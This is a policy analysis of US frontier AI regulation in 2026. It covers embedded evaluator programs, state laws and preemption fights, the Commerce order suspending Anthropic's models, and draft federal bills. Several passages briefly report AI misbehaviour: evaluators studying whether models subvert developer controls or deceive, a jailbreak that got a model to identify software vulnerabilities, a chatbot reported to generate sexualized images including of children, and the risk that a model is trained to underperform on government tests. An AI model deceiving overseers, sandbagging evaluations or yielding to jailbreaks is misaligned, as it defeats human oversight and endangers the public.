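
### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies began giving outsiders access in late 2026, more than a year before the first Illinois audits are due. On October 15, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) linked this to a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's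 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

That power had a large effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, and it listed what it could and could not discuss, but readers still had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

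OpenAI announced a more limited program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has a six-person team at the company for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behavior such as deception.

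In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's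 pledge.

These evaluators can examine things an Illinois auditor might never see, such as how training affects a model's behavior or whether a company's own tests work. But the companies set the terms. OpenAI's program was narrower than the promise Altman had made two months earlier, and no state law required him to keep it. Apollo itself had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programs "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on companies' decisions.

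Illinois requires outside review but limits it to a narrower question. The two approaches could complement each other, because methods evaluators develop inside the companies could become the "best practices" that Illinois auditors must follow.

### Whether three states make a national standard

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging common model for the states. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker presented his state's law as a response to federal inaction, saying "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

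| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Statement of ownership | None | Every two years | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

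For published documents, the three laws largely work as a national standard. A developer that posts a safety framework on its website for California has posted it for everyone, and because the definitions match, it can use much the same document in all three states. The Illinois audit should have a similar effect, since people in Texas will be able to read the published summary. But California's law alone brought about most of this publication. The other two laws provide backup in case a court strikes down one of the three.

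Confidential reports do not automatically reach other states. A company that tells New York about an incident within 72 hours can wait until the fifteenth day to tell California, and it does not have to report to the other 47 states. New York and Illinois may share reports with other authorities but are not required to.

The shared standard is also mostly about disclosure. None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk or lets an official delay a release. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definitions and gaps, including the compute threshold and the probable exclusion of human-led cyberattacks. Their laws also leave out thefts of model weights that hurt nobody, and set no fine for smaller frontier developers that fail to report incidents.

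Illinois has tried to keep its rules uniform by barring cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The clause would stop Chicago from passing its own audit law for frontier developers, but not from regulating hiring software. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore overstates the clause's scope in describing it as reserving all AI regulation to the state.

The act also lets companies comply by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is ever adopted. That rule would have to require comparable outside audits, so a weaker one could replace Illinois's law only if Congress overrode the state.

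More states could strengthen the common standard or break it up. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed frontier laws, but neither state has enacted one. Michigan's House Bill 4668 departs from the standard by using a spending test. If enacted, it would make companies work with two definitions, but it would also cover some capable models just below 10^26 operations that no state's law covers now.

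## Attempts to block state AI laws without a federal replacement

On May 22, 2025, four months before California enacted SB 53, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by a single vote. One of its provisions would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision, and President Trump has since pursued a similar result through an executive order, court filings and threats to withhold money. Neither the House provision nor the order would have imposed a federal safety duty on frontier developers to replace the state laws.

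### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The House text would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, though states could still have passed such laws. The text exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws with criminal penalties, and generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Ordinary negligence and consumer protection law would therefore have remained enforceable, but SB 53 would not have, because it puts special duties on AI developers and enforces them with civil penalties.

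Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive part of $500 million in new broadband funding. States could have refused the money and kept their laws, but critics feared that the wording also endangered grants from an existing $42 billion program.

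Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted such laws and child safety laws, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have cancelled much of the exemption. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and moved to strike the whole provision. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it.

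The margin of the vote to remove the provision overstates the opposition to it. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters had little reason to go on record for a provision that was going to fail, and even Cruz voted against it. State legislators still took the result as permission to continue. On July 10, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) wrote in *The State of State AI Law* that legislators saw a window to shape AI policy beyond their own states.

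House Republican leaders tried again that November, when they considered adding preemption to the defense bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so it attracts unrelated provisions that would struggle to pass on their own. The leaders gave up in early December for lack of support. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) calls this effort "even-less-successful" than the first.

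### The December 2025 executive order

The White House was already drafting an order as an alternative. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds* describes a draft dated November 19, and Trump signed the final version on December 11. Morrison Foerster (2025) suggested that the order relied on agencies' existing powers because of "the uphill battle in Congress".

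By then, the federal government had fewer plans for overseeing frontier developers than it had two years earlier. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had directed the Commerce Department to collect safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Issues Executive Order*, 2025).

The order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) assigns seven tasks. By December 2026, the agencies had finished only a few.

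| Task | Who | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Justice Department | January 10, 2026 | Set up January 9 |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Apparently still unpublished |
| Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Not released by late September |
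| Consider similar conditions on other grants | All agencies | No date | No sign by June of money withheld |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state laws | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list comes out | Deadline apparently not yet running |
| Explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1, apparently not final |
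| Recommend legislation to Congress | White House advisers | No date | Framework released in March |

Baker Botts reported that the litigation task force had filed no suits at first, partly because the order expected Commerce to identify the laws to challenge. On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 AI act. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

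The Justice Department's intervention was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). It is unclear whether the task force was responsible. The department's announcement did not mention the task force, and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not immediately say whether it was involved. Colorado replaced the 2024 act three weeks later, so the argument about it lost most of its practical importance.

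The Justice Department created another AI task force in November 2026 to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Unlike the litigation task force, which targets state laws, this one targets people who misuse AI.

The broadband penalty and the FCC's deadline both depend on Commerce's list. The list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The second description could be aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which consist largely of disclosure duties. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted in May that Commerce had still not published the list. The delay may be of some use to the administration,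 because it can worry every state legislature without giving any state a decision to challenge in court.

The broadband money comes from the same $42 billion program that critics worried about in 2025. Up to $21 billion of it remains for purposes other than building networks, such as mapping coverage and helping people get online. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that Arielle Roth, who runs the program, told a House hearing in June that there was "no final decision" on the AI notice. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

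Matsui's objection is legally strong. The Supreme Court has long required Congress to state the conditions on its grants clearly, and the order applies the penalty only as far as federal law allows. But the threat can still have effects even if it is unlawful. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that, as of September 29, Commerce had released neither the AI notice nor the general guidance on spending the money. States with no AI laws were therefore waiting too.

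California accepted $1.4 billion from the program in November (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). The disputed condition concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The dispute did not settle whether the state could lose any of the remaining money because of its AI laws.

### Exemptions and the March 2026 framework

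The order's text protects fewer state laws than the White House promised when it said it would leave alone those on child safety, consumer protection and fraud. The text exempts child safety laws, most rules on data centers and computing infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. It allows for exemptions on other topics but does not name frontier safety. All of these exemptions limit only the legislation that White House advisers could recommend, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one.

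The advisers' recommendation came out in March 2026 as a "national policy framework". According to ABC News, it urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's approach and to pass legislation protecting children, intellectual property and free speech. The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it. Legislation on those three subjects would not replace the state frontier laws, since a federal child safety statute would not require developers to test whether a model can attack a power grid. Some later bills in Congress combine preemption with duties for frontier developers.

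### The FTC's theory of accurate AI

On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the FTC's March deadline, the agency's two commissioners approved a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban on deceptive practices that the agency also uses in privacy cases.

Suppose a company adjusts its tenant-screening software so that it rejects fewer applicants from one group. A landlord who does not know about the adjustment buys the software expecting the most accurate prediction. On the FTC's theory, the company may have deceived the landlord, even if it made the change to comply with a state law. A state law that required the deception would conflict with Section 5, and the FTC (2026) describes such a law as "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict.

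The FTC used Colorado as its example, but Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out that the state had already repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination. The proposal also objects to the new act, since the text reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to Colorado's "recently revised" act. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC is concerned that developers could be liable under the new act for discrimination by their customers and might alter their models to avoid liability.

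The preemption argument is weak because the company can obey both laws by telling the landlord about the adjustment. The remaining claim is that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of the FTC Act. Moriarty notes that the Supreme Court has narrowed this kind of argument, and that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might answer that state laws may push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That could be true of some complex models, but it is a reason to require better disclosure before cancelling a state's law.

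A policy statement also does not bind courts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the agency that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced (EFF (2026)). Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Stateline that the statement's real effect would be "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

Even if courts accepted the theory, it would have little effect on the state frontier laws, because publishing a safety framework does not change a model's answers. A developer might train a model to refuse requests for attack software. That departs from what the user asked for, but an open refusal does not deceive anyone.

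### xAI's lawsuits and the Constitution

A company can challenge a state law without waiting for the federal government. xAI has done so in California, Colorado and Minnesota, relying heavily on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In Colorado it argued that an AI model is itself protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026).

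The California case may matter most for frontier laws. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law exposed its trade secrets and forced it to speak. A district court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California has asked that court to affirm the decision, arguing that transparency serves "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

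SB 53 also makes AI companies publish information, so a broad ruling for xAI could endanger it. Courts are generally more willing to let states require plain facts about a product than opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A summary of training data is closer to plain fact than those reports were. SB 53 is harder to classify because it requires both facts, such as a model's release date, and explanations that involve judgment, such as which risks a developer considers unacceptable.

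In Minnesota, xAI is challenging HF 1606, the ban on "nudification" technology, arguing that it restricts speech based on its content. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, and asked for an emergency order two days later, just before the law took effect on August 1. The court refused on July 31 because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. On September 4, the court denied a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law during the case. AI Challenge Watch records that the judge again cited the delay, found no irreparable harm and held that the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day.

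The Justice Department supported xAI in August with a statement of interest, a filing that lets the government comment on a case without joining it. The department invoked Trump's order and objected that Minnesota's definition of an intimate image was broader than the federal one, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Minnesota's definition would cover, for example, an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. That may show that the law is badly drafted, but a state law does not conflict with federal law merely because it is broader, since a company can comply with both by following the stricter one.

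The filing also showed that the White House's promise about protecting children meant little in practice. Minnesota's attorney general pointed to the record of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

Trump's order puts more weight on interstate commerce, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists among the possible grounds for lawsuits. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden that trade far more than the local benefit justifies. Influence on other states is usually not enough to invalidate a law. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly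 all of the affected pigs. SB 53 would probably be easier to defend, since it treats companies from every state alike and several of the largest developers are Californian.

The legal theories would have different consequences for a future federal law. If a court struck down SB 53 as a burden on interstate commerce, Congress could still enact the same duties, but a ruling that compelled safety reports violate the First Amendment would bind Congress too. Companies that want national rules to replace state ones therefore take a risk by arguing the First Amendment, because winning could also block the national rules.

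### The case for a single national rule

Trump argues in his order that 50 regulatory systems make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a company with ten employees must read the same statute as one with ten thousand. State laws can also conflict, for example if one state requires companies to correct unintended differences between groups and another forbids them to consider group membership. The order gives no estimate of the total cost, so the cost is hard to compare with the harm that the state laws might prevent.

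A more fundamental argument is that a strict rule in a large state can become the rule for people who had no vote on it. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so it cannot easily build one version for California and another for Texas. The risks are also national. An attack on a regional power grid may affect several states, and federal agencies have intelligence about foreign hackers that a state disaster office does not.

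Trump has also argued that conflicting state rules are too dangerous while the United States is racing China for AI superiority. If American companies lost their lead, they would have less influence over how the world builds and secures powerful models, and the United States might face a rival with better cyberweapons. On this view, even a modest delay could be harmful.

These arguments are stronger against laws on hiring or lending software than against the frontier laws. The heaviest frontier duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in 2025 that state frontier bills could produce a patchwork or form the basis for a common standard, depending on whether they converged. The three enacted laws converged, and even copied one another's definitions. They also require developers to describe how they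 protect models from theft, which should help against China if it makes companies take security more seriously.

The argument that frontier risks are national supports federal regulation, but it is a poor reason to stop states from regulating them while Congress does nothing. If the House moratorium had become law in July 2025, it would have lasted until 2035. A developer that tested a model's ability to attack industrial software and concealed an alarming result could still have faced a lawsuit after a disaster. But no state could have enforced a duty to publish a safety framework, follow it or report an incident, and no federal statute would have imposed one.

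The loss would have been smaller than it sounds, because the state laws probably leave out attacks led by humans and give nobody the power to stop a release. Some companies would also have continued to publish voluntarily. But the moratorium would have prevented states from fixing those weaknesses for ten years, which is a very long time in AI. Unlike the moratorium, the CAN-SPAM Act replaced California's stricter rule on unwanted email with a federal one.

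Supporters of state laws do not necessarily oppose national ones. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Congress could give companies uniform rules without creating a gap if preemption began only when an equivalent federal duty took effect. Illinois's frontier law already has a clause on equivalent federal rules that works similarly.

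## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

By June 2026 Congress had not blocked the state AI laws or passed its own law on frontier models, and California's SB 53 was the only state frontier law in force. That month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models three days after their release. The department acted under export-control law, which regulates what American companies may send abroad and contains no rules on the safety of AI models.

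### Mythos and the voluntary arrangements

The White House's alarm over Mythos in April followed a warning from Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the company shared Mythos with only a limited group of companies and institutions because the model's ability to find software flaws made wider distribution too risky. No law required this restriction, and Anthropic chose the group's members.

Federal officials could test such models only if the developers agreed. The main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Since 2024 the agency has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not make the testing public or include every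 frontier developer. They also gave CAISI no power to delay a release.

President Trump added another voluntary arrangement on June 2. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

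The order could still help protect the power grid. It directed agencies to help local utilities get defensive tools and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. But the Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short. The order also classified models only by their cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

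### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a license to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. The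 letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026).

Americans could in principle have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The order therefore protected Americans partly by accident. It did not forbid Anthropic from serving a US citizen living in Ohio who was planning to attack the power grid. A company that already verified its customers' citizenship could have obeyed the order and left that person's access in place.

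The government and Anthropic still disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that every other model it tested could do this too, including its older and smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its account is much more specific than the government's, which officials have not backed with published evidence.

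On June 26, Commerce let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards.

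Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it weakens the case for the order, because the government's main public complaint was that the old safeguards had failed.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that could also have military uses. The department usually does this through public rules, but it can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein found no earlier case of the government using export controls to restrict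 access to an AI model.

Lutnick's letter cited a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a provision on temporary controls for emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the first fits the order poorly because the rule covers only certain countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Users with no link to military intelligence, such as a hospital in Canada, also lost access.

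The order relied on the concept of a "deemed export" to cover foreigners inside the United States. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The concept works reasonably well for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle model weights, because the weights are the technology itself, but less well for customers, who get answers to their questions without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself "release" it.

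The department could argue that customers can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. The deemed-export rules already exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop hacking tools. That might justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them, which was the point in dispute.

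Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The doubts are greatest for ordinary customers, who were nearly all of the people affected. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion Legaltech, which sued over the order on June 23, argued that the models were "informational materials" that the government may not restrict. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case did little to settle the question.

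### What process Anthropic had

The letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. The company could apply for a license or try to persuade Lutnick to change his mind. It had no hearing before the order took effect, and the government had published no standard for it to meet. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, so Anthropic could mainly argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

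Other agencies had no required role either. The State, Defense and Energy Departments help review applications for export licenses. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need their approval. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had assessed the model's risks itself and that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House.

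On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same ability, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. In a normal licensing process, a company would know most of these answers before it applied.

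Part of the difficulty was that neither the government nor the industry had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
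- how easily other people could find the technique.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first point. The government might have scored it differently, but the two sides would have been arguing about the same thing. Companies should not have the final say over such a scale, because it would determine when officials can interrupt their sales.

### What California's law required in the same weeks

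SB 53 applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if their training had passed the compute threshold, as one outside estimate suggests it had. In that case Anthropic had to follow its safety framework and publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by June 9.

The law required little after Amazon found the jailbreak. A jailbreak that reveals software flaws without hurting anyone is not a critical safety incident, so Anthropic did not have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Amazon did not have to report it either, because it had only tested another company's model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also probably leaves out cyberattacks in which a person directs the model, as happened in this jailbreak.

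Nobody appears to have accused Anthropic of breaking its framework or making a false statement, so California's attorney general had no grounds for a penalty. SB 53 would not have let him withdraw the model even if an Anthropic safety employee had warned him of a much greater danger.

New York nearly had such a power by then. Under the original RAISE bill, which would have taken effect around March, the state could have asked a court to stop the release. The state would have had to show a judge its evidence, Anthropic could have responded, and the state might have lost.

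### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. It had planned a general release but, at the government's request, started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

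A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Kessler's testimony that month made that denial harder to believe. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the distribution of their models if they did not follow the path in the June order.

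In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He makes the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. He argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together let the President decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product is unlikely to treat the next request as optional.

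This is a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI. Lutnick's letter required a license, and OpenAI waited for permission that no statute required. But licensing systems usually oblige every company in a field to apply. Here, a frontier developer can release a model without contacting the government and break no federal rule, unless it has already received a letter. The arrangement is closer to a veto that officials can use when they notice a problem, and they may not notice a dangerous model from a smaller company with no testing agreement.

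The administration finished its voluntary framework around August 1 but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides agreed on a narrower request later that month, but on October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found.

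The list of withheld records includes a seven-page framework and 28 messages naming partners cleared to use a covered model before release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Nearly all the messages are emails to AI companies, and they date from June 25, the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch, to September 17. They support Conner's view because they suggest that officials were clearing customers individually for months.

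The government's reasons for secrecy include national security and the confidentiality of companies' customer lists. Both are reasonable reasons to withhold some details, such as the classified hacking tests. A developer that had seen a test could train a model to do badly on it, and an attacker could learn from it which abilities the government fears most. They are less convincing reasons to withhold the whole framework, including who makes a decision, how long it may take and whether a company can appeal.

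### Emergency powers and their cost

The best argument for the government's approach is speed. Commerce acted three days after the models' release, while California's attorney general could only have checked Anthropic's paperwork. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks claimed, even a clumsy order could have prevented serious attacks. If it wasn't, the order made two products unavailable for 18 days. Conner himself accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

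However, defenders had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did, and they lost access along with everyone else. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The order may have increased the risk to a utility trying to secure its control software during those two weeks.

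The government's discretion is a bigger problem. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had declared it a "supply chain risk" after contract talks broke down. A federal judge ruled in August that the government's actions in that dispute were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Rozenshtein noted that the administration reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. These facts don't prove that the export order was retaliation, and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act. But without published evidence or a common standard, outsiders cannot rule out retaliation.

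An uncertain legal basis could also make the power fail in an emergency. Anthropic complied within hours and then negotiated, but a company that believed the order was unlawful might keep its model online for American customers, or for everyone, while it fought in court. The power is even weaker against a model whose weights anyone can download, because the government cannot recall the copies, and export rules generally exempt software that its developer has already published.

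Both sides of the dispute accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's statement on the night of the order supported such a power, provided it came through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein and Conner also want Congress to write the rules, and Conner would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Such a statute could keep most of the June order's speed by letting a restriction take effect at once and requiring officials to justify it to a judge within days. It could also cover American users and dangers other than hacking, without treating a chatbot's answer as an export.

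## The Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and rival federal bills

Two members of the House published a draft federal law on frontier models on June 4, 2026, eight days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. One of them, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept federal preemption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had persuaded her. Their proposal has changed twice since, most of all in how much power it would leave to the states.

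### The June draft

The Great American AI Act had 45 sections, many on schools, jobs and research. Its frontier provisions borrowed heavily from SB 53. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day of a continuing violation counted separately, so a company that went a year without a framework could owe $365 million.

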